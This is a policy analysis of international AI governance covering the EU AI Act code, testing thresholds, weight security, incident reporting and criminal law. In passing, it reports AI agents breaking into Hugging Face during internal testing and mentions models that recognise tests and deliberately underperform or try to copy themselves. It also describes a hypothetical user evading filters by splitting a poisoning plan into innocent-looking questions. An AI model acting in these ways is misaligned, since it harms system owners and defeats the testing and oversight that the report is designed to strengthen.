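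Governments don't all want the same thing, however. Britain refused to sign the Paris statement of 2025 because it thought the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and because it had national security concerns, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. Britain's current prime minister, Andy Burnham, has offered AISI's expertise and plans to make AI a priority when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Japan's Sanae Takaichi also favours technical cooperation, but stresses that states may monitor models in different ways. Neither position requires a government to accept outside inspectors.

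Many developing countries want access as well as safety. At Bridgetown, Mottley complained that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. She said that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and that her government needs a way to switch off the AI it buys. The switch would have to be a condition of purchase. A small country can write that into a contract without waiting for a treaty, though a seller might refuse the terms and give up the sale.

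Guterres has proposed a fund to help poorer countries build AI capacity, with initial pledges of around $3 billion. The summit's declaration names no donors. Delegates at the July dialogue also discussed processors that countries in a region could share, but this too is only a proposal. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Bridgetown summit that AI was sometimes moving faster than safety and that it needed to spread faster in the global South.

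Access and safety can conflict because cheaper and more widely available models reach more criminals, but wider access helps with safety testing. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN panel, says that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. A safeguard tested only in English may therefore fail in another language. Speakers of that language need money, training and access to the model to test it.

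### Whether voluntary promises are empty

Critics have a good case that these texts promise more than they deliver. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face long after the company had signed the Seoul commitments, even though it had tested and documented its models as promised. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, an article in the Canadian technology publication BetaKit, questions how effective the Paris Call can be without the United States, China, Google and Meta, and notes that nobody has explained how to enforce it. Some politicians think the approach is too weak. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US Congress, wants an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence.

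Another risk is that promises take the place of laws. A government under pressure to act can point to a signed declaration, and a company can say it has already agreed to independent testing. The White House accord could have this effect because the president who sponsored it opposes most regulation.

One counterargument is that voluntary agreements can make binding ones easier to write. Several leading companies had no public framework for dangerous abilities before the Seoul summit and have published one since. Lawmakers can copy or tighten those frameworks. The Paris Call also commits companies to specific actions, such as admitting independent experts, so journalists and competitors can notice if they don't comply. The absence of the American and Chinese governments matters less when developers themselves sign, because OpenAI and Anthropic can admit an evaluator without waiting for the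 US government.

The evidence so far supports this reply for what companies publish, but not for what they do. Companies now disclose much more about how they assess misuse, but it is much less clear that a declaration has ever caused one of them to delay a model it would otherwise have released. A fair early test of the Paris Call would be whether the public repository exists in a year and contains any result that a signatory would have preferred not to publish.

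### The instruments compared

The table gives the number of signatories on the date shown, since several texts are still open.

| Instrument | Who had joined | What it covers on misuse | Binding? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, November 2023 | Names deliberate misuse, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | No | Nobody |
| Secure-by-design guidelines | Agencies of 18 countries, November 2023 | Theft of models and tampering | No | Nobody |
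| Seoul commitments | 16 companies, May 2024 | Severe risks, as each company defines them | No | Mainly the companies |
| Council of Europe convention | 10 signatories, September 2024 | Use of AI by public authorities against human rights | Yes, for states that ratify, once in effect | A conference of the parties and national oversight bodies |
| Paris summit statement | 58 countries, February 2025 | General principles for civil uses | No | Nobody |
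| New Delhi declaration | 88 countries and organisations, February 2026 | General terms only | No | Nobody |
| Call for Control | 22 leaders, 21 September 2026 | Use in line with international law | No | Nobody yet; proposes a UN institution |
| US-China dialogue and channel | Two governments, 25 September 2026 | Undefined "incidents" | No | Nobody |
| White House accord | Six companies, 29 September 2026 | Companies' internal controls | No | External auditors and board committees |
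| Paris Call | 6 states and 10 companies, 9 November 2026; 18 state leaders and 11 AI leaders, 23 November | Evaluation for cyber, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical misuse | No | Independent experts test models, but nobody checks compliance |
| Bridgetown call | Its two hosts, 23 November 2026 | Proposed tests of advanced models | No | Nobody yet |

Among the texts of late 2026, the Call for Control, the Paris Call and the Bridgetown call all ask for independent evaluation of advanced models and for states or companies to share reports of serious incidents. The White House accord includes outside auditors, and the channel between Washington and Beijing partly serves the purpose of sharing incident reports. Governments that disagree on most other issues have therefore accepted some form of outside scrutiny or of warning one another.

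No instrument in the table sets a common numerical threshold, such as a test score or an amount of computing power, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. None provides for fines, trade restrictions or any other penalty, and Macron's idea about market access is still a proposal. None gives an outside inspector the right to enter a company that refuses. None forbids a specific form of state repression, such as using AI to compile lists of people for detention without trial. The convention comes closest, but a government can avoid most of its duties by invoking national security.

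## What a baseline on development would specify

To fill those gaps, negotiators would have to agree on which models a baseline covers, who tests them and what a developer must do about the results. They could start from the European Union's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice, which already address most of these points in far more detail than the international texts do.

### The European working text

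The AI Act applies to companies that sell AI in the EU, including foreign ones. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55 requires the makers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks (roughly, harm on a large scale), track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

Engineers need more detail than that, so independent experts spent nine months drafting a code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part, which turns the four duties into ten commitments. Signing is voluntary, but regulators assume that a company following the code is complying with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).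 Meta refused, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", ITPro reported. Meta must still obey the Act, but it has to prove its compliance another way.

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency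 measures* (2026).

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, possibly within the month. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent questions and was assessing the answers. So although the European text is detailed, nobody yet knows how well its wording will hold up in a dispute.

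### Which models are covered

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals published since 2023, finds that most proposals for an international agreement define their scope by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate this number before training starts. Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable, and the necessary chips come from a few suppliers, which makes large training runs easier to detect.

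The proposals in the review set their lowest thresholds anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so a threshold of 10²¹ would cover many models that few people now consider dangerous. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes less effective as training methods improve. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. A developer who needed 10²⁵ operations to train a dangerous model this year would need about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for an equally dangerous one next year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ the year after. A rule that started at 10²⁵ operations would not cover either of the later models.

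More models exceed the threshold as developers keep spending more on training. The chairs who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ within a few years, including many well behind the frontier. A threshold that is too high to catch a particular danger can therefore also be too low to single out the leading models.

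Fixing one of these problems makes the other worse. Regulators would have to lower the threshold to keep covering models with the dangerous ability, but raise it to limit the duties to frontier models. For misuse, covering the dangerous ability matters more, because older models stay dangerous.

Capability thresholds track danger more closely than compute thresholds do. They would also cover a model that a developer distilled from a stronger one with little compute, or a small biological design tool. But a developer can't measure a capability until it has at least partly trained the model, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. Some models can also recognise a test and deliberately perform below their ability.

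Negotiators could combine the two measures. Any developer planning a training run above a certain size would notify its government and carry out short tests. Stricter duties would begin when a model reached a dangerous level of ability, whatever its training compute. The EU already has parts of this system. The European Commission says developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The code also requires them to define risk levels by measurable abilities. Small biological design tools would need their own entry in the text.

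The agreement would also need a way to revise the numbers. The code's chairs suggested regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency changes between them. In the example above, the compute needed would fall ninefold between reviews. Scholefield and colleagues cite one proposal for an annual meeting in Geneva and another for revisions every couple of months. Governments could hardly renegotiate a treaty that often, so they would probably have to let a technical body change the numbers within agreed limits.

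Small developers have reason to worry about paperwork, and the code lets smaller companies submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside testing. Both concessions seem sensible, but a complete exemption would be harder to justify, because a dangerous model is no safer when a small company makes it. A baseline also needs a rule for older models. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* explains that models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. That gives companies time to adapt, but it also leaves a gap if one of those models turns out to be dangerous.

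### Testing for dangerous abilities

Under the code, developers must assess four risks for every covered model:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers;
- loss of control.

This list omits ordinary fraud and sexual imagery, although developers must consider whether their models create other systemic risks, including from abuse imagery. The omission is reasonable in a rule about frontier models, since much smaller models can produce a fake voice or photograph. A separate EU ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material has applied since 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

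**Who tests**

The code requires independent evaluators as well as the developer's own team. An independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. Developers are exempt from using one if their model is shown to be as safe as an earlier model, or if they search and can't find anyone qualified. The second exemption is understandable while there are few evaluators, but a developer might not search very hard. A baseline could close this gap by having governments keep a list of approved evaluators and assign one when a developer finds nobody.

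Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal in which accredited private companies would run standard tests that need no special access, and public bodies with security clearance would run those involving the gravest risks. Under an international agreement, a government might refuse to let foreign officials examine the inner workings of its companies' models, and countries would then have to accept one another's test results. This would also answer part of the objection about cost, since a developer could take one thorough test instead of a separate one in every country where it sells.

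Public evaluators need enough staff to do this. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The code's chairs had endorsed a proposal for 100 people in the AI safety unit. According to an open letter described by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and the EU should build the capacity to verify them. Few countries could afford even a team of 36, which is another reason to share results.

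**What access they get**

The code gives evaluators access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, the model's written reasoning, and technical details of how it works. It suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Evaluators must also try as hard to bring out the model's abilities as the malicious actors they are worried about would.

A month of testing can put a developer at a commercial disadvantage when competitors release new models every few months. Developers can reduce the delay by starting the tests before training is finished. They can also skip outside evaluation when a new model scores no higher than an approved earlier one, which keeps the cost of minor updates down. But regulators should watch for a series of small improvements, each compared only with the last, that could add up to a large one.

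**When they test**

A rule could require testing during training, before internal use or before release. Release is the easiest event to identify, but the attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal test. The AI Act has exemptions for research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the agents' attacks. Bloomberg's sources think the attacks could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

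The code requires a full assessment before a model goes on sale and lighter tests at intervals during development. Developers choose and justify those intervals themselves. Scholefield and colleagues propose that public safety institutes approve them.

A baseline could limit a model to isolated testing until the developer completes a full evaluation. Only then could the developer give the model internet access or let it work on the company's own systems. The baseline couldn't require a full evaluation before any internal use, because evaluators have to run a model to test it. Limiting early use to isolated testing would put some burden on research, though much less than requiring permission for every experiment.

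**What counts as too much risk**

Negotiators also have to decide whether to measure uplift from a fixed starting point or to measure only the marginal risk of each new model. Under a rule that let each release raise a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task by up to 5 percentage points, five releases that each raised it by 4 points would all pass. If uplift were measured against the tools available before the first release, the second release would exceed the limit.

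Measuring a model's danger from a fixed starting point can be unfair if an equally capable open-weight model is already in circulation. Blocking a monitored service then does little to stop criminals and may push legitimate users towards the unmonitored model. A baseline could reasonably keep the fixed starting point but allow a narrow exception for abilities that are already irreversibly public. The exception should apply to each ability separately, since a model that is mediocre at programming might still be unusually good at virology.

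Proposals also differ on who has to prove what. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to provide positive evidence of safety, with the researcher Luca Righetti. Righetti points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Answering biology questions well, for instance, doesn't prove that a model can help a novice make a weapon. He wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a controlled trial with novices.

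Such trials are slow, as the 2025 laboratory study showed. Miotti and Wasil's approach avoids that delay, but they concede that nobody can yet explain a model's reasoning well enough to prove the model safe. The code takes a middle course by requiring the developer to justify its conclusion that the risk is acceptable and to leave a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that might fail.

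### Safeguards and the protection of weights

The baseline has to specify what developers must do once a model reaches a threshold. The code asks developers to say in advance what they will do at each risk level, but it lets them define the levels and choose the measures. A common rule could require particular measures, such as filters and identity checks, or a result, such as safeguards that withstand expert testers for a set number of weeks. Particular measures are easier to inspect but may become obsolete. A required result leaves engineers free to improve their methods, so it suits a long-lived agreement better, provided the testers are independent.

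The table gives an invented example of how thresholds could determine a developer's duties.

| What the model can do | Hosted access | Protect the weights against | Publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability above the agreed level | Developer's choice | Ordinary criminals | Allowed |
| Significantly help novices with a known weapon, or attack weakly defended networks alone | Filters, monitoring and identity checks for risky work | Professional criminal groups and insiders | Only if the ability stays below this level after hostile retraining |
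| Replace leading weapons specialists, or attack well-protected networks alone | Vetted users only for the dangerous abilities | Foreign intelligence services | Not allowed |

Protecting weights deserves its own clause because anyone who steals them can remove all the other safeguards. The code requires each developer to name the attackers it is defending against. These must include at least insiders and a group roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. The developer must keep a register of every copy of an unreleased model, encrypt the weights and limit who can reach them. It must also isolate the model, in case the model tries to copy itself.

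That minimum doesn't explicitly include foreign governments. The code refers developers to a RAND report that defines five security levels by how capable an attacker each can stop. The highest levels are expensive and would slow researchers down, so a baseline shouldn't require them for every model. It could tie each level to a capability threshold instead. A company might need its government's help to resist a foreign intelligence service, and the agreement could allow for that.

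The code does not require developers to protect a model's weights if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. This exemption sensibly avoids wasted effort, but here too each dangerous ability should be compared separately.

### Conditions for publishing weights

Under the code, developers should restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risk becomes unacceptable, but nobody can recall published weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends testing for the worst case before publishing a model's weights, including the possibility that someone deliberately retrains it to cause harm.

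For this test, evaluators would take a copy of the model, remove its refusals and train it on material related to the dangerous task. If it then crossed the capability threshold, the developer couldn't publish the model's weights. The evaluators would have to decide how much effort to put in, since a $1,000 test is weak evidence of what a well-funded group could do. They also can't test methods that nobody has invented yet, so a model just below the threshold might cross it a year later. Open weights therefore need a wider safety margin than a hosted service.

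A less restrictive rule would require developers to offer a new model as a hosted service for a few months before publishing its weights. Defenders would have time to prepare, and the developer could learn how people were misusing the model. A delay is also easier to justify than a ban when the evidence is weak, because the public still gets the benefits of open weights.

Either rule would leave most open-weight models alone. Critics could still fairly object that only large companies can pay for thorough tests, so open development might be limited to those companies. Publicly funded testing for universities and small developers would help. The rule would also achieve little if an equally capable model appeared in a country outside the agreement, so this is one of the clauses that depend most on which countries join.

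### Reporting serious incidents

A reporting clause first has to define an incident. The code covers four kinds of harm that a model contributed to, directly or indirectly, and sets a deadline for reporting each.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
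| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Developers have more time to report a death than a stolen file, presumably because a cyberattack can still be spreading, while it may take longer to establish whether a model contributed to a death. They can send an incomplete first report but must update it at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident. Submitting a report does not count as admitting wrongdoing.

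According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the code leaves some questions unanswered, including the criteria for reporting serious incidents. Negotiators could set numerical thresholds, such as a minimum amount of damage or length of disruption, so that companies in different countries report the same kinds of events.

The deadlines start when a developer learns that its model was involved, or has good reason to suspect it. This is fair to a company that couldn't have known, but it gives a careless one little reason to look. In the Medicare case, a five-day deadline counted from OpenAI's internal record of 12 August would have fallen on 17 August, about eight weeks after the break-in. The baseline should therefore require monitoring as well as reporting.

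The baseline also has to specify who receives the report. Under the code, developers report to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities in Europe, so it wouldn't have ensured that Australia learned of the Medicare incident. An international clause could require the first government to receive a report to pass it to any country where people or computers were affected. The developer should also have to warn the victim directly, because the victim may need to change passwords long before officials have processed the report.

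**A foiled attempt**

Suppose a man uses a hosted model to plan how to poison a town's water supply. He splits the task into innocent-looking questions, and the filters miss them for three days. Then account monitoring detects the pattern. The developer closes the man's account and calls the police, who arrest him before he has bought anything.

Nobody was harmed, so under the code this was a "near miss", a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The developer would have to take it into account when assessing the model's risks, and update its report to the AI Office if the event seriously weakened the case that the model was safe. But none of the deadlines in the table would apply, even though the same trick might work on a competitor's model the next day.

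A rule to report every foiled attempt would give regulators too many reports to review, because large services block many harmful requests and some innocent ones. If the filters had refused the man's first question, other developers would have learned little from the case. A baseline could require a report within five days when a safeguard failed and the attempt could plausibly have led to a serious incident. Developers could report the rest as totals every three months.

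Different recipients need different information. The police need the identity of the man who got past the filters, but other developers need only his method. Regulators need enough detail to judge whether the repair was adequate. The public could see annual figures and a general description, because a full account would teach others the method. Companies will also want to protect trade secrets, which is reasonable unless they use secrecy to hide the cause of a failure.

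European experience suggests that individual reports aren't enough. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said companies had reported incidents but Brussels still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. The Commission learned of some cases from the press. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. A standard form with a running total would have answered both questions.

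### People who report dangers from inside

Employees may know about a danger months before a regulator does, but they risk their jobs by reporting it. The code lists a policy of not retaliating against people who give authorities information they reasonably believe to be true, but only as an example of a healthy company culture, which is weaker than a direct prohibition. The code's chairs acknowledged that existing legal protection had gaps and asked the AI Office to set up a channel for anonymous reports. The office has since introduced a whistleblower tool with confidentiality measures, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

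An international clause protecting whistleblowers would have to cover employees as well as contractors and outside evaluators, who often do the testing. It should void any term in an employment contract that forbids speaking to a regulator. It also needs to work across borders, so that an engineer in California who warns EU officials about a model sold in Europe has the same protection as one who warns American officials.

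Companies may fear that an angry employee will leak trade secrets or make false accusations. The requirement of reasonable belief excludes deliberate lies from protection, and reporting to a regulator through a confidential channel puts secrets at less risk than going to a newspaper. Some protection for public disclosure is still necessary in case the regulator does nothing. Without it, an employee whose government had close ties to the developer might have no effective way to raise a concern.

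### American state laws

The United States has no equivalent federal law, but California and New York have passed their own. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both set their threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's, and most of their duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue test spares small companies, but it could also miss a dangerous model from a well-funded start-up with few sales.

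Both laws rely mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. California generally allows 15 days for a report, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger, while New York allows 72 hours. California also protects certain employees who report dangers.

American state penalties are much smaller than Europe's. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $3 million for a repeated one. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million under the EU's AI Act. Illinois has legislated too, so developers already face several sets of American rules. A common definition of an incident would save them work and might be an easier first step than agreeing on thresholds or fines.

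### What the treaty proposals agree on

Scholefield and colleagues found broad support for using a training compute threshold as a first filter, revising it regularly, and requiring outside audits of models above it. The proposals differ on how far governments should go. Some would let companies continue if they passed tests. Others would move development above a second threshold into a joint international laboratory, and a few would ban development above a third threshold. One proposed ban starts at 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, only two and a half times the EU's threshold, and would probably cover many models already on sale.

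Researchers also disagree about the legal form a baseline should take. Supporters of a treaty want binding duties and an institution similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Sceptics expect rivalry between states to make ratification impossible for years and prefer to build on voluntary standards. A framework convention would fall between these positions, with governments first agreeing on general duties and later adding detailed protocols, as they did for climate change.

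Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional treaty." Public AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and examine models above it during development. If an institute found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, from misuse or loss of control, its government would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management. Ideally, the treaty would also cover military and government models, with no exemption for an international laboratory. To be effective, it would need both the United States and China to join.

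The proposal has the advantage of stopping development only when evaluators find a reason. It also gives developers an incentive to invest in safety, since better safeguards could keep a model below the unacceptable level. But it relies heavily on tests that aren't yet reliable. Scholefield and colleagues themselves quote AISI as saying that evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Two competent institutes could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a government might pressure its own institute to approve a national champion's model. The treaty would therefore need to provide for a second opinion from abroad, with a short deadline so that a dispute didn't pause development indefinitely.

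It would also require far more political agreement than exists. Scholefield and colleagues wanted incident reporting to come first, partly because they expected that people might support strong measures only after seeing concrete harm. The events of 2026 partly support this expectation, since the Call for Control came soon after the Hugging Face break-in, but the Call imposed no duty to pause. Governments could adopt common incident reports and accept each other's test results now, without agreeing on when a model is too dangerous to build.

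## What a baseline on use would specify

Rules for developers can make a model harder to misuse, but they don't punish the person who misuses it. Criminal law often does, regardless of the tool used. Poisoning a reservoir, for example, is illegal whether the advice came from a chatbot or a chemistry textbook. A baseline on use therefore needs fewer new rules than a baseline on development, and mostly has to fill gaps in existing laws and treaties.

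### What is already unlawful

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons since 1975. The Chemical Weapons Convention has done the same for chemical weapons since 1997, and also bans their use. Both require members to stop people on their territory from doing what the state may not do. Neither mentions AI, but both define a weapon largely by its purpose, so they cover a new toxin designed with an AI tool as soon as someone makes it to hurt people.

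The law on cybercrime is patchier. Members of the Budapest Convention of 2001 must outlaw hacking and computer fraud and help one another obtain evidence. The convention had 82 parties on 2 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). The United States is a party, but China and Russia are not. A later protocol, meant to speed up the exchange of electronic evidence, had four of the five parties it needs to take effect and another 48 signatories. CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws* adds that, by the end of 2025, only 54 per cent of states broadly had specific powers in place to secure such evidence.

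The UN adopted its own Convention against Cybercrime, which Russia had initiated, in December 2024. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatories, not including the United States, and three ratifications. The convention takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification, and states can sign it until 31 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. At the current pace of three ratifications in a little over a year, reaching 40 would take more than a decade, though the pace may pick up as parliaments finish their work. For now, the convention is mainly useful as a text that many governments have already accepted.

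### Resolution 1540 as a model

A treaty binds only the states that join it. For weapons of mass destruction, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) got around this problem. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind every UN member, so no state had to sign anything. The resolution deals with "non-state actors", meaning people and groups who act without a state's lawful authority, and it works in five steps:

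1. States must give such actors no support in getting nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
2. Each state must pass and enforce laws against their making, acquiring, possessing, transporting or using these weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and financing.
3. Each state must control the materials. It has to keep count of them, guard them, police its borders, license exports and check who will finally use what it exports.
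4. States report to a committee of the Council on what they have done. The Council asked for the first reports within six months.
5. States that lack the laws, experience or money can ask for help, and the Council invited others to provide it.

A small country that has no law against private groups stockpiling anthrax must pass one. If it has nobody who can draft the law or inspect a laboratory, it can ask for lawyers and trainers. It also reports to the committee on what is still missing.

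The weaknesses are mostly in the later steps. Laws have to be "appropriate" and "effective", but each state largely decides what that means. The Council called for reports without making them compulsory, and it set no penalty for a poor one. By the committee's 2016 review, more than a dozen states had still not filed the report due in 2004, and controls tended to be weakest for biological materials. WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’* (2022) reports that the committee's mandate runs until 30 November 2032, which leaves it plenty of time to pursue states that have not filed.

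The sequence of outlawing, reporting and helping would transfer well to AI, because each country could write its own law and those without one could get help from others. The resolution's controls on materials are harder to copy. A state can lock up a vial and check that it's still there, but it can't do that with a file that thousands of people have downloaded. The controls also extend to "technology", but only if a treaty, an international arrangement or a national list covers it. A state could put the weights of a dangerous closed model on its list, which would help against theft and export.

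A binding Security Council resolution on AI also looks unlikely. Any of the five permanent members could veto it, and the United States rejects global governance of AI. Some governments would object in principle to 15 states legislating for the other 178. Willing states could still agree among themselves to follow the same steps.

### Which acts should become crimes

Governments are already debating whether AI needs its own criminal offences. In January 2027 they will discuss whether to negotiate a protocol that would add offences to the UN Cybercrime Convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that China wants to criminalise intentionally spreading false information with AI. It reports that Russia wants a long list of offences, including extremism and the criminal use of AI, plus a clause preserving the criminalisation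 of any other intentional unlawful act that causes substantial harm through computers. The United States considers negotiations premature because nobody has yet tried the convention in practice, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*.

Norway has proposed a more useful test, advising against a new offence if technology doesn't materially change the nature, scale or impact of the act, or if an existing agreement already covers it. The table applies the second condition to the convention's text, as reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025).

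| Act | Does the convention already cover it? |
|---|---|
| Using an AI agent to break into a network | Yes, as illegal access |
| Imitating a relative's voice to get money | Yes, as fraud by deception |
| Selling a model retrained mainly for hacking, for use in attacks | Yes, as misuse of devices |
| Selling a model retrained mainly for fraud | Not under the clause on devices |
| Publishing a sexual deepfake of an adult | Probably not |
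| Making a realistic abuse image of an invented child | Yes, but a state may exclude it |

General offences cover most misuse, so a separate crime of "hacking with AI" would only add a dispute in court about whether the program was AI.

The convention does leave a gap for sexual deepfakes, however. It defines an intimate image as a visual recording that was private when someone made it, and a fabricated picture of a woman who never undressed in front of a camera doesn't obviously fit. The clause also covers only distribution, and Qatar has declared that it doesn't consider itself bound by the clause, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. A baseline could cover any realistic sexual image of an identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent, whatever the method. It could also stop letting states exclude images of invented children, since investigators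 may be unable to tell them from photographs of real children.

The clause on devices has a narrower gap. It forbids supplying a program "designed or adapted primarily" for breaking into, intercepting or damaging computers, if the supplier intends that use. It doesn't cover someone who retrains an open-weight model to run romance scams, although he might be an accomplice to a particular fraud. Extending the clause to fraud, abuse imagery and weapons would be simple. The words "primarily" and "intends" need to stay, because without them the clause could apply to anyone who publishes a capable general-purpose model.

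Tying the sentence for a crime committed with AI to the number of victims or the damage would punish large-scale abuse more heavily without overstating the seriousness of incidental AI use. Some legislators may prefer a longer sentence for any crime committed with AI, but that would treat a fraudster who uses a chatbot to correct his spelling the same as one who uses software to telephone 10,000 pensioners.

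### Intent and ignored warnings

*Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, a report for the Paris Peace Forum by Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025), uses the term "adversarial use" instead of "malicious use", partly because intent is difficult to establish. That works for a policy paper, but a criminal court has to consider intent to avoid punishing people for accidents. It can infer intent from what someone did. A man who asks how a toxin works could be a student, but an innocent explanation becomes less plausible if he has also rented a garage under a false name and asked how to put the toxin into a ventilation system.

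The UN convention requires intent for its main offences and lets states decide whether to punish attempts and preparation. Resolution 1540, however, requires them to outlaw attempts. A baseline could require the same for mass-casualty weapons and attacks on vital services. For preparation, it should require a practical step beyond asking questions, such as buying materials, because otherwise a crime novelist's research might count as an offence.

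An offence that requires intent does not cover reckless operators. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, would probably not be an offence under the convention. A lesser offence could apply to anyone who knows there is a serious risk that an agent will enter other people's systems and runs it anyway without good reason. It would still not cover managers who were merely negligent, as OpenAI's may have been, but fines under the rules for developers suit them better than prison.

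Providers are a harder problem. The convention requires states to be able to hold companies liable, under criminal, civil or administrative law, for intentionally taking part in the offences it defines, but a company that leaves a warning unread doesn't intend the crime. Viet Nam, one of the few states to have ratified, has also declared that it will apply criminal liability to companies only as far as its own criminal code provides, according to the Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*.

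China's proposal goes much further. Companies that provide advertising, technical support or payment services could be liable if they "should have known" that criminals were using them. A company could not avoid liability by choosing not to check. But a cautious company might close any account that seemed slightly suspicious, because it could be liable for missing a criminal and would lose little by turning away an innocent customer.

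A narrower rule would make a provider liable to the victims if it met four conditions:

- It received a specific and credible warning, from outside or from its own monitoring.
- It had the power to act, for example by closing an account.
- It failed to act within a reasonable time.
- Acting would probably have prevented the harm.

Under this rule, the publisher of an open-weight model wouldn't be liable for copies it can't control, but a website would be liable if it kept offering a version retrained for fraud after such a warning. The provider would also need to be free to contest a warning, because otherwise a government could use warnings to get a critic's account closed.

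### One crime in three countries

An invented case shows how these clauses would work together. A man in country A rents an AI agent from a company in country B. On 1 March he sets it to scan hospital networks. A security firm notices and emails the company enough detail to find the account, but nobody replies. On 20 March the agent locks the records of a hospital in country C, and the man demands $200,000.

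By 27 March, the police in C have traced the agent to the company. The company deletes its customers' records after 30 days, so the evidence from 1 March will be deleted in four days. A formal request for the records could take five months. Under the UN convention, states must be able to order someone to preserve data promptly, for up to 90 days, and may allow renewals. C asks B to issue such an order, which protects the records until 25 June. B has to renew it once to cover the five months.

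Preserving the records doesn't let anyone in C read them. The convention does let C demand a subscriber's name and payment details directly from a foreign "service provider" that offers its services in C. But that term covers services that let people communicate, or that store or process data for them. An AI company could argue that its customers are operating software, not communicating. A baseline should settle this by explicitly including companies that host AI models.

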